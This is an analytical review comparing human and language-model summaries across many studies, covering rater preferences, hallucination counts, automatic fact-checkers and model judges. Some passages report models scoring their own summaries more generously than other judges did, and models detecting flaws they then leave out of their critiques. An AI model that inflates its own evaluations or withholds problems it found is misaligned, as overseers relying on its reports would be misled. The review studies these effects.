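In a follow-up from the same group, *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), the model's summaries did better than the experts'. Fifty lay readers read expert-written summaries of three Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote each reader a summary based on the conversation. Medical annotators chose four test questions per review, so the maximum score was presumably 12. Readers averaged 9.83 with the personalized summaries and 9.03 with the experts' (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.21 to 1.39). They also rated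 the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities they scored.

But readers had already learned something from the chatbot by the time they read its summary, and they always read the experts' summaries first, so they had more practice by the second half. The result shows that a conversation followed by a tailored summary can work well, but not that GPT-5.2 would beat an expert if both wrote one summary for everyone.

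Chan and colleagues found no correlation stronger than 0.08, in either direction, between ratings and comprehension. They take this to mean that perceived quality doesn't reflect actual understanding, but the evidence is thin. With only 50 people, the study could have missed a true correlation of 0.3. The correlation also compares people with one another, so it mainly shows that generous raters don't understand more than harsh ones. It doesn't show whether a given reader learns more from the summaries they rate higher. Guo and colleagues came closer to testing that, because their analysis allowed for differences between readers.

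### Is it a mistake to prefer fluent prose?

Fluency is part of the quality of a summary. The Daily Mail bullets about the Hermes handbag were disjointed and hard to follow, which made them a worse summary. Someone who prefers a clearer text because they understand more from it has judged correctly. On this view, a study that ignored style would measure the wrong thing, and GPT-3's popularity with people who hadn't seen the article would be partly deserved.

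This defence is weaker when clearer summaries are less accurate. *FactPICO* (2024) describes this trade-off in three models' plain-language summaries of medical research. GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote simpler summaries than Alpaca, but theirs contained more false additions.

Chan and colleagues saw something similar when they gave GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader. The abstract supported 97.6% of the claims in summaries written without the profile, but only 92.3% to 95.2% of the claims in summaries written with it. GPT-5.2 also added explanations from outside the abstract, and the share confirmed by retrieved research fell from 64% to about 50% when it had the profile. GPT-5.2 did the checking itself, using only five snippets of research for each explanation, so some of the unconfirmed ones were probably true. Still, a reader who understands a false explanation may be worse off than one who is confused.

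An experiment could separate the two accounts by varying style and accuracy independently. An editor would polish half of a set of summaries without changing any facts, and researchers would then plant an error in half of the polished summaries and half of the unpolished ones. Each reader would rate one randomly assigned version and answer questions written from the source by someone who hadn't seen any of the summaries.

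If polish helps people understand, their test scores should rise along with their ratings. If it only pleases them, their ratings should rise but their test scores should not. If it hides errors, readers of the polished versions should believe the planted errors more often.

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions that a model had simplified, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. Readers found the simplified texts easier, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale. However, the study compared these texts only with the difficult originals, not with simplifications written by people.

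A cheaper test would be to let raters choose a summary, show them its errors, and let them choose again. Raters who switch probably missed the errors the first time, and those who keep their choice may value the writing more than accuracy.

### Can a model help raters find the errors?

Someone has to find a summary's errors before raters can be shown them, and a model can do some of that work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries written by models and by people, including summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead.

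Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. On most tasks they were also better at criticizing their own work, even though that work was harder to criticize, and they could use the critiques to improve their summaries. But Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models may detect problems that they leave out of their critiques, so a critique that lists no problems is weak evidence that a summary is sound.

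Researchers have also tried having a model do all the judging. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tested a method that used GPT-4 to score summaries. On individual news summaries, its scores correlated at 0.274 with the content-unit scores, compared with 0.468 for a count of words shared with the reference. The comparison favors the word count because the content units came from the same references. By 2026, Chan and colleagues were using GPT-5.2 to check medical summaries claim by claim, after testing its verdicts against those of medical annotators. Neither study tested whether people choose better summaries when they can see a model's findings.

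In the worked case, the human summaries would come out ahead only if critiques raised the share of errors that raters notice from 30% to more than 83%. The critiques would also have to avoid false alarms, because a rater who trusts a mistaken critique will reject an accurate summary. A fair test would therefore supply critiques of both the human's summary and the model's, and count how often the critiques of each were wrong.

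## How do 2026 models compare when content and style are scored separately?

In June 2026, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues reported that people's summaries still beat those of five leading models. Raters scored informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately, then ranked the summaries overall. The human summaries scored highest on informativeness and faithfulness, and slightly below the best models on coherence. They also ranked first overall, which is harder to explain, because raters in most earlier studies had preferred the models' summaries overall.

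### The documents and their human summaries

The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each wrote one summary of up to 1,024 tokens per document, following detailed instructions for that kind of text. Three raters judged the summaries of each of 1,820 documents.

| Documents | Human summary | Number rated |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | Synopsis by hired annotators | 300 |
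| Scientific papers | News article about the paper | 300 |
| Groups of news articles on one event | Unclear | 200 |
| Research talks | Abstract of the paper presented | 300 |
| EU laws | Official summary | 720 (30 in each of 24 languages) |

Most of these references are much harder to beat than a news site's highlight bullets. Some of the writers knew the research far better than a model that had just read the paper or followed the talk. *SciNews* (2024), which introduced the science-news dataset, reports that researchers or their institutions supplied the articles and editors then revised them. The abstracts also came from people describing their own research.

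Models helped write the synopses of the novels. For *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) had several commercial models draft a synopsis of each chapter. Annotators picked out the important events, merged them and rewrote the result in their own words. If the drafts conflicted, the annotators asked a model to find the relevant passage and corrected the mistake themselves. They were told to stick to the plot, even if that made the synopsis less coherent. On this dataset, the 2026 models' summaries were therefore compared with ones that people wrote with help from 2024 models.

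The news dataset is the strangest choice because it has no reference summaries to compare with a model's. Huang, Laban and colleagues built it in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023) to test whether a summary covers the points on which news outlets' reports differ. Its reference is a set of questions and answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and extracted the answers from each article, and people checked them. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues don't explain what they showed their raters in place of a reference summary.

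### Small leads and large win rates

The human summaries won 66% to 90% of comparisons in the overall ranking. On the five-point scales, they led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than they did on coherence. On conciseness, only Gemini 3.1 Pro differed significantly from the human summaries.

An average lead of less than half a point is compatible with a win rate of 90%. Raters give whole-number scores, so two good summaries often tie. Suppose the human summary scores one point higher than the model's on informativeness in 50% of cases, one point lower in 10%, and the same in the other 40%. Its average lead is 0.4 points, and its win rate on informativeness, with ties split evenly, is 70%. The overall ranking allowed no ties. If the human summary were also slightly more faithful, and raters used that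 to settle all the ties, it would win 90% of the time.

The high win rates therefore show that raters often preferred the human summary, but they don't measure how much better raters thought it was. The wins over the five models also aren't five separate pieces of evidence, because each rater ranked all six summaries together. A rater who put the human summary first gave it a win over all five models at once.

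The human lead on content is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was statistically significant for all five models on both informativeness and faithfulness. However, the significance tests pool the five datasets, and 720 of the documents (40%) come from the EU law dataset. That dataset has the same laws in many languages, so some of the 720 may be translations of one another.

Length probably doesn't explain the human summaries' lead on informativeness, although the team didn't hold the summaries to a common length. As a demonstration, the team had each model write an abstract of the study, and Kimi's included the claim that the models had compressed their sources less than the human writers had. The researchers checked the abstracts for errors and didn't mark that claim as one. If it is right, the models had more room for content and still conveyed less of it.

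### Could better instructions close the gap?

To see how much the instructions mattered, the team tried several versions of them on 120 documents, 24 from each dataset. In one, the models got just one sentence asking for a summary. In another, they first listed the three to five most important claims and the evidence for each, then wrote the summary from that list. In a third, they wrote a draft, checked it against the source for errors and omissions, and revised it. The table shows the average percentage of comparisons that the human summary won on each quality.

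| Instructions | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed (main test) | 71 | 68 | 42 | 49 |
| Single sentence | 75 | 74 | 50 | 53 |
| List key claims first | 66 | 65 | 42 | 54 |
| Draft and revise | 69 | 64 | 44 | 56 |

With the one-sentence instruction, the models lost their advantage on coherence and fell further behind on content. Many people ask for summaries in roughly this way, so the main test may overstate how well the models summarize for ordinary users.

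Listing the claims first cut the human lead on informativeness by about a third. The human win rate was 25 points above an even split with the one-sentence instruction and 16 points above with the list. Revision improved faithfulness more than informativeness. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues think the models deleted content they had low confidence in while revising. With so few documents, shifts of three or four points could be due to chance.

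The team also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. No win rate changed by more than three points.

None of these variations put the models ahead on content, but a user could try others, such as combining the list with several rounds of revision or having the model repeatedly check its summary against the document for omissions. The team acknowledges that such systems, or models tuned for summarizing, might do better.

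### New summaries for 120 documents

The original references had been public for some time, so the models might have seen them in training. The team therefore commissioned new summaries of 120 documents from the 81 crowd workers, who got the same detailed instructions as the models and weren't allowed to use AI tools. The table shows how far the original and new human summaries led the average of the five models, in points on the five-point scale.

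| Documents | Informativeness: original | New | Faithfulness: original | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Science news | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| News groups | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Research talks | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| EU law | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The human lead on content grew on all five datasets, while the models kept a slight advantage on coherence. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure to the references had made the gap look smaller than it was.

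That explanation doesn't fit the design of the test. A model that had memorized a reference and borrowed from it would write a better summary than it otherwise would, but this would help it equally against the original human summary and the new one. The same models summarized the same documents in both comparisons, so the gap should grow only if raters liked the new human summaries more than the originals. The simplest reading is that they did, by about 0.05 points on average.

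The crowd workers' new summaries still led, even though the workers had the same purpose as the models and no inside knowledge of the research. That shared purpose makes their summaries a closer comparison than a press office's news article or a paper's abstract, which arguably has a different purpose from the summary a model is asked to write. The new summaries also supply the missing human summaries for the groups of news articles.

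Oddly, though, crowd workers with two hours per document outscored researchers' own abstracts and the EU's official summaries. They may have benefited from instructions that closely matched the raters' criteria. Some may also have broken the rule against AI tools, which is hard to enforce online.

The novels raise a more serious doubt. About 45% of the texts in that dataset are longer than 56,000 tokens, and a token of Chinese text is usually at least one character. At a normal reading speed of 300 characters a minute, a text of that length takes more than three hours to read, but the workers had two hours to read it and write the summary. Unless their 24 texts were among the shorter ones, some workers must have skimmed or skipped parts. Yet their summaries scored 0.45 points higher on informativeness than the models' summaries. The workers may have skimmed well, or the raters may not really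 have checked how much of the novel each summary covered.

### Models as judges

The five models also judged the summaries, this time for 11,499 documents. They used the same scales as the human raters and ranked all six summaries of each document.

Model judges also have biases. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of summaries for coverage, showing it each pair in both orders. Its verdicts were consistent only 60% of the time. In 18% of cases it chose whichever summary came second, and in 2% whichever came first. When it scored summaries one at a time, it tended to score a shorter version higher than an extended one.

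Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues shuffled the summaries and hid who had written them. The judges' preferences matched those of the human raters on 72% to 84% of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. Random choices would match on about half.

The shuffling doesn't stop a model from favoring its own writing, so the main results exclude each model's scores for its own summaries. In these results, the judges scored the human summaries higher than every model's, by 0.24 to 0.47 points on informativeness and 0.34 to 0.53 on faithfulness, which is close to the gaps in the human ratings. The models' advantage on coherence mostly disappeared. The human summaries scored slightly higher on coherence than those from GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen, and only Claude's and Kimi's scored higher than the human ones.

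The team then put the self-judgements back, and the human lead shrank for every model on every quality. The size of the change shows how generous each model was to itself. With five judges,

average with self-judgement = (4 × average of other judges + own score) / 5

so the model's own score differs from the average of the other judges by five times the change. For faithfulness, that gives:

| Model | Human lead without self-judgement | With self-judgement | Implied favor to itself |
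|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Claude and Qwen each scored their own summaries at least a full point higher for faithfulness than the other judges did, on a scale that spans four points. Some of this gap may come from general leniency, since a judge that gives every summary high marks also raises its own average. The comparison can't separate leniency from self-preference.

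The paper describes self-preference as mainly a problem for coherence and conciseness, because those were the only qualities on which any lead reversed. But those leads were so small that a slight change in scores could reverse them. The average change was 0.14 points on faithfulness and 0.06 to 0.08 on each of the other qualities. In its abstract of the study, Gemini wrote that self-judgements mainly inflated scores for informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers marked this as an error, although the figures support Gemini's claim about faithfulness.

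When a model checks its own summary for mistakes, a favorable result therefore deserves less weight. A different model is a better choice, although models with similar training may miss the same mistakes.

### How the raters were chosen

The human raters agreed unusually well, with an alpha between 0.70 and 0.84 for every quality on every dataset. In the study of freelance news writers, alpha for overall preference was 0.07. Much of the higher agreement here comes from how the team selected its raters.

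Five experts with doctorates, one for each dataset, first scored the summaries of 20 documents in their field. Candidate raters then scored the same summaries, and the team accepted the 167 of 787 whose scores correlated at 0.65 or higher with the expert's on each of the four qualities. During the main test, the team reminded raters of the guidelines whenever alpha fell below 0.70, and excluded anyone whose correlation with the other raters dropped below 0.60. It calculated the reported alphas after those exclusions.

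This screening removes careless raters, whose scores make real differences look smaller, but it also removes careful raters whose tastes differ from the expert's. Each dataset had only one expert, so one legal scholar set the standard for EU law in 24 languages and could use translation software for those they didn't read. If that scholar valued detail over readability, every rater who passed would too.

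The experts didn't know which summaries were human, so the screening didn't deliberately favor human writers. But specialists probably care more about content than most readers do. Like OpenAI's coached contractors in 2020, these raters applied a standard that someone had chosen for them. The results are a good guide to the preferences of readers who share the experts' priorities, but less so to those of the other 620 candidates.

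The length of the documents is a bigger worry. According to the instructions given to the models, a text in the novels task might exceed 100,000 characters, which would take about five and a half hours to read at a normal speed. To do the job properly, a rater would have to read all of it before checking six summaries against it. With 300 novel extracts and three raters for each, it is hard to believe that the raters did this every time.

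Alpha for the informativeness of the novel summaries was 0.84, the highest in the study, although one might expect raters to agree least on these texts because people who skim will read different parts. Raters may have relied on something visible in the summaries themselves, such as the number of named characters and plot events. That would favor the human synopses, whose writers were told to include a lot of plot. It would also explain how the crowd workers' summaries could score so well when the workers had too little time to read the longer texts. This is a guess. A comprehension test would show whether people learn more about the novel from the human synopses.

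The worry applies less to the other datasets, because a rater can get through a group of news articles or a conference talk in a reasonable time. The human lead on content was only slightly smaller on those datasets.

### Why did people win the overall ranking this time?

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that overall judgements tend to hide the models' weaknesses on content because fluent writing impresses raters. That may be true of earlier studies, but raters in this study preferred the human summaries overall, so something else must also have changed.

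Better human summaries partly explain this result. In 2020 and 2023, raters mostly compared model summaries with Reddit postscripts and website bullets. This time, the human summaries included official ones and ones written by crowd workers who had far more time than the freelance news writers.

The documents also differ. A summary of a short news story is unlikely to leave out much that matters, since any competent writer will choose roughly the same facts. A law or a scientific paper gives the writer far more to choose from, so judgement about what to include can make a bigger difference.

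The order of the tasks may also have contributed. Raters scored all four qualities, two of which concern content, before they ranked the summaries. In many earlier comparisons, raters only picked a favorite. Someone who has just marked a summary down for two unsupported claims is unlikely to rank it first.

People don't always win when qualities are scored separately. OpenAI's raters scored them that way in 2020 and still favored the model's summaries over the reference summaries written by Reddit users. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) found no significant difference between the experts' summaries and Claude Sonnet's on any of four scores. Separate scores show where each summary is stronger, but the outcome still depends on who wrote the summaries and what they were summarizing.

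Researchers could easily measure the effect of task order by showing the same six summaries to two groups of raters and having only one group rank them before giving any other scores. If the models did much better in that group, that would support the idea that raters reward fluency when they make quick overall judgements. Comparing groups that were screened differently would show how much the choice of raters matters.

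The finding that people beat the models comes from one preprint, and no replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Developers have released stronger models since the team ran its tests in the spring, so the exact gaps are probably out of date. The finding that models are weaker on content than on style has better support, because it held for five models from different companies and under every set of instructions.

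### Longer papers

The human lead also grew with the length of the source. The team split the scientific papers into three equal groups by length and compared the human news articles with the average of the five models. The scores presumably come from the model judges, since the analysis appears with their results. A positive number means the human summaries led.

| Length of paper | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
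|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Longest third | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

People's lead on informativeness was three times as large on the longest papers as on the shortest, and the models lost their small advantage on coherence. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues point to evidence that models tend to miss information in the middle of a long input. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models summarizing ten news articles mostly used the first and last few.

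That is a plausible cause, but the human writers were researchers and their press offices, who already knew each paper's main finding, and that advantage would grow with the paper's length. Someone reading a long paper for the first time might struggle as much as the models did. The crowd workers' summaries could be used to test this, but this dataset has only 24 of them, too few to split by length.

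### Whole books in 2021

Models once did far worse on long texts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize entire books, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. They divided each book into short sections and had the model summarize each section, then summarize groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten, so a 100,000-word book would become 10,000 to 20,000 words after the first step and 1,000 to 4,000 after the second.

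For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020, too recent for the model to have seen in training. Two people read each book in full and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. They judged quality relative to length, so a longer summary wouldn't score higher just by containing more. Unlike most raters of long summaries, these people had certainly read the source.

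Wu and colleagues found that the human summaries were significantly better on average. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too. Wu and colleagues wrote that the model's summaries often read like a list of events and lacked coherence, though coherence is now the quality on which models do best.

Working in sections caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Mistakes and omissions also accumulated. If each step kept 80% of the important points, only about half would remain after three steps. The method was especially bad at themes that build up through small details, because each detail was too minor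 to be included in the summary of its section.

Current models can read a long document all at once, so they no longer need to work this way. That should prevent errors like the false proposal, but the results for long scientific papers suggest that models often still give too little weight to details in the middle.

### Short and long summaries of the same meetings

The length of the summary matters too. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) tested four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro) on transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York. Each chatbot wrote short summaries of about 200 words and long ones of about 500. The team used three prompts for each length and ran every prompt five times.

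On short summaries, every chatbot except Gemini did better than the people. The chatbots' summaries contained more facts and almost no hallucinations. The simplest prompt, a bare request for a short summary, produced the most accurate results. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found the opposite with their one-sentence instruction. The difference may be that a short summary of a meeting needs less guidance.

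People outperformed the chatbots on long summaries. The chatbots' long summaries included only about half the facts in the human ones, and had more hallucinations than the chatbots' short summaries. People took three to four hours to write each long summary, while a chatbot took about a minute. CJR recommends that journalists use chatbots for short summaries, with a person checking the facts, and not publish the long ones.

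The same meetings produced opposite results, so the length of the source can't explain the difference. A short summary needs only the main decisions, which are usually easy to find in the minutes, while a long one also needs secondary points that the writer has to search for in three hours of discussion. The people who spent half a day on each summary had time for that search.

The figure of one-half is hard to interpret because, as with content units, a chatbot got no credit for a relevant fact that the human summary had left out. Suppose a meeting produced 60 facts of roughly equal importance, and a 500-word summary has room for 30. Two writers who each chose 30 at random would share about 15, so each would appear to have missed half of the other's facts. Real writers don't choose at random and should agree on the most important facts, but two good reporters might still share well under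 100% of their material. Comparing each human summary with a second reporter's would have shown how much overlap to expect.

The test was also small, and the team compared the chatbots' summaries with its own. Raters who didn't know the source of each summary would make the comparison fairer, since the team could have been too kind to its own work or too hard on it.

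## Do people or models make more factual errors?

The answer depends on which human summaries are compared, and on whether a true statement that isn't in the source counts as an error. In 2023, Pu and colleagues reported 151 hallucinations in human reference summaries and 43 in GPT-4's. In 2026, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used a model to check summaries claim by claim, and people's summaries scored higher for accuracy than those of five newer models. The two studies used different documents, human summaries and rules about evidence, so both results can be right.

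### Most of the human errors in 2023 were additions

For each of their five tasks, Pu and colleagues had annotators look for sentences with hallucinations in the 50 human summaries and in GPT-4's summaries of the same items. The counts of additions in the table are calculated from the percentage of hallucinations they reported as extrinsic.

| Task | GPT-4: all | GPT-4: additions | Human: all | Human: additions |
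|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news stories | 8 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Groups of news stories | 5 | 2 | 62 | 45 |
| English news in Chinese | 16 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Computer code | 9 | 3 | 46 | 41 |
| Total | 43 | 17 | 151 | 107 |

Of the 151 hallucinations in the human summaries, 108 were on two tasks, summarizing groups of news stories and summarizing computer code. These tasks also had the highest shares of additions, which made up 73% of human hallucinations on the news stories and 89% on code. Excluding additions removes GPT-4's lead on code, leaving it with 6 hallucinations and people with 5. Across all five tasks, GPT-4 then has 26 and people have 44, and most of that difference comes from the groups of news stories.

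Nobody checked which additions were true. If all of the human writers' additions were true and all of GPT-4's were false, the human writers made 44 false statements and GPT-4 made 43. If the reverse is true, the human writers made 151 and GPT-4 made 26. The result could therefore be anything from a near tie to a large lead for GPT-4.

Even the 44 may be too high, because at least one statement marked as an error seems to have been true. The statement was that a woman's death at a Disneyland parking structure was the second in three months. She died in February 2023, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *Woman dies after falling from Disneyland parking structure* (2023) that a man had jumped from the same structure in December.

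The counts are also noisy. The Chinese references for single news stories were translated from the English ones, so unsupported additions should usually have carried over. But the number of additions fell from 8 in English to 5 in Chinese, while contradictions rose from 5 to 10. Translation errors could explain some of the new contradictions, but the annotators probably also distinguished the two types differently. A difference of a few errors, such as 16 against 15, therefore means very little.

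The code references have a more ordinary explanation if they were programmers' own comments, as in many datasets of this kind. A programmer may note something that isn't in the code, such as what a function is for or which other part of the system calls it, and that can be the most useful thing to know about the function.

### One sentence under two rules

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example that shows how the two rules differ. A BBC article reports that "Mr Juncker" spoke to the European Parliament about plans to distribute asylum seekers. BART, an older summarization program, produced a one-sentence summary that gave his full name and his job, neither of which was in the text it had received.

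| Part of the summary | Source only | Source plus outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| He spoke to members of the European Parliament | Supported | Supported |
| He said Europe can't house all the misery in the world | Supported | Supported |
| His first name is Jean-Claude | Unsupported | True |
| He is President of the European Commission | Unsupported | True |

BART's summary gives Mr Juncker's correct title, which is not in the source. The summary therefore fails if only the source counts as evidence but passes if the checker can look things up, and it is probably better than one that never explains who he is. If BART had called him President of the European Council, a different post that someone else held, the summary would have failed under both rules, so a source-only check does not distinguish the right title from the wrong one.

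Cao and colleagues checked the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 of BART's summaries of XSum articles. The article supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were absent from the article but true, 14.8% were absent and false, and 1.9% misrepresented something in the article. About half of the added details were therefore true. The real share may be higher, because the team counted an added detail as false if an online search neither confirmed nor refuted it.

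Maynez and colleagues had found that fewer than 10% of additions were true, but they tested other programs and marked whole stretches of text, which can be wrong in more ways than a single name can. The share of true additions evidently varies a lot with the program and the unit counted, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for current models, let alone for people.

Checking a summary only against its source article is much easier than checking whether its details are true, which helps explain why the method is popular. Cao and colleagues could detect additions with 92.9% accuracy just by looking for each detail in the article. The same method was only 81.3% accurate at judging whether the detail was true, which is worse than the roughly 85% they would have scored by calling every detail true.

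Their own program scored 91.0% on truth by comparing two probabilities that a language model computes for each detail, one based on the rest of the summary alone and the other based on the rest of the summary and the article. If the article barely raises the probability, the detail is probably a guess.

### Does the reader want additions?

A source-only rule penalizes a science journalist who explains what a ribosome does as heavily as one who invents a statistic.

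People who ask for a summary of a document often want only what is in that document. Suppose a summary of a company's annual report mentions a real lawsuit that the report left out. The reader will think the company disclosed it. In a summary of a contract, a witness statement or the minutes of a meeting, a true addition can be as damaging as a false one. The reader also can't easily check the addition, because it isn't in the document.

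Whether an addition counts as an error depends on the task, and the instructions should settle this before anyone starts counting. In the 2026 study, the researchers told the models not to add anything when summarizing four of the five datasets. For the fifth, science news, the models could define technical terms and use analogies. The researchers did not control what instructions, if any, the people who wrote the original references had followed, so those writers' additions might break rules they had never seen.

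A fairer count would separate statements that contradict the source, additions that are true, and additions that are false or that nobody can confirm. Readers could then decide whether the true additions bother them.

### Checking claims against the web in 2026

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used four existing automatic fact-checking methods on the summaries of all 11,499 documents. Each method splits a summary into small claims and looks for evidence for each one. SAFE, for example, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops the irrelevant ones, and runs up to five rounds of web searches on the rest. Three methods score a summary by the share of its claims that have support. The fourth, VeriScore, gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 and takes the average. With these methods, a long summary doesn't score lower just because it makes more claims, which could happen with the 2023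 counts.

In the main test, either the source document or the web could support a claim. The human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on average, which means 4 to 13 more supported claims in every hundred. The team then repeated the test with only the source document as evidence.

| Documents | Human summaries | Average of five models | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | 0.063 |
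| Science news | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| Groups of news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 | 0.065 |
| Research talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | 0.064 |
| EU laws | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.063 |

People still scored higher than the models on four datasets, although the result for groups of news articles is hard to interpret because that dataset had no reference summaries. On science news, all five models scored higher than people. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this to background information that the human writers added, and report that the human score rose to about its level on the other datasets once web evidence was allowed again.

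The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The human science summaries are published news articles, the EU's official summaries are on its website, and abstracts of research papers are easy to find online. The team doesn't mention excluding these pages from the search, so a claim in a press office's article could be "supported" by a copy of the same article. The models' newly written summaries had no such advantage. The 120 summaries the team commissioned from crowd workers would make a cleaner test because they had never been online, but the team reports only ratings for them.

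This problem can't explain why people lead in the source-only results, which didn't use web evidence. I would therefore give more weight to the lead of about 0.06 for novels, talks and laws than to the larger leads found with web evidence.

GPT-5.4 did all the splitting and checking for all four methods, so a mistake it tends to make could affect all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent checkers would be. GPT-5.4 was also one of the five models being tested. In the source-only results, it scored highest of the models on every dataset except EU laws, by at most 0.007. This could reflect a slight bias toward its own summaries or slightly better accuracy. Such a bias would reduce the human lead, so it can't be the reason people scored higher.

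The scores also shouldn't be read as the share of claims that are true. Taken at face value, a human score of 0.850 on EU laws would mean that 15% of the claims in official summaries lack support in the law. Some of those claims may really be absent from the law, but GPT-5.4 probably also missed evidence in long documents or split sentences into claims that no longer made sense. The comparison between people and models is fair only if such mistakes affect both sets of summaries about equally. They may lower the human scores more, because people's summaries used a more varied vocabulary and followed the order of the source less closely, which makes matching passages harder to find.

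### Eight errors in five abstracts

The five models also wrote abstracts of the 2026 paper itself. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked every claim in these abstracts against the paper and found eight errors, one or two in each abstract. Claude wrote that the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, when it used Krippendorff's alpha, and that there were eight linguistic measures, when there were seven. Gemini renamed one of the fact-checking methods. The paper reports that people led the models by 0.08 to 0.13, and Qwen attributed the top of that range to SAFE, although the paper gives no separate range for any method.

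These are small errors in fluent sentences, and a reader who hadn't studied the paper would be very unlikely to notice them. None of the eight is useful background. That fits the team's view that people mostly add context on purpose while models mostly add things by accident, but five abstracts of one paper are too few to establish it.

The team didn't report checking its own abstract in the same way. It says human summaries are more reliable "particularly for claims involving reasoning or synthesis", but the paper gives no scores for different types of claim, so a strict checker would have marked this as unsupported too. GPT's and Kimi's abstracts made similar statements, and the team didn't mark those either.

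### How often do current models add unsupported claims?

Most measurements of current models don't include human summaries for comparison. The best-known is a leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. The version it launched in late 2025 has models summarize over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to law. The instructions forbid inference and outside knowledge, and limit each summary to a fifth of the article's length. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

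Stronger models didn't do better on this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. One possible reason is that models built to reason draw more inferences, which the instructions prohibit even when the inferences are correct. Rates were also higher for longer and more technical articles.

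FaithJudge, a related project, uses a model to judge outputs and gives it examples of hallucinations that people have marked. It covers question-answering and other tasks as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists 12 models, with hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of these.

Two 2026 studies include human summaries, and they found opposite results. One is by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, and the other is *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. In the second study, the human-written reference summaries scored between 76.9 and 84.9 out of 100 for faithfulness on screenplays, media interviews, everyday conversations and meetings. The researchers write that people's summaries fell well short of the leading models' and were worse than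 even the weakest small model's.

| Measurement | What counts as a failure | Models | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | A summary that the detector flags | 3.3% (best); 13.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Not tested |
| *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* | A response that the judge flags | 6.3% to 20.7% | Not tested |
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, source only | A claim without support | 20% to 28% | 15% to 31% |
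| Conversation study | Lost points for faithfulness | Lower than the human rate for leading models | 15% to 23% |

The rates in different rows aren't comparable. If 20% of a model's claims really were unsupported, and failures were independent, a summary with 20 claims would contain at least one failure 99% of the time. Yet Vectara flags only about one summary in ten for many strong models. The documents differ, but no plausible difference in their difficulty would explain this gap, so the checkers must also differ in strictness.

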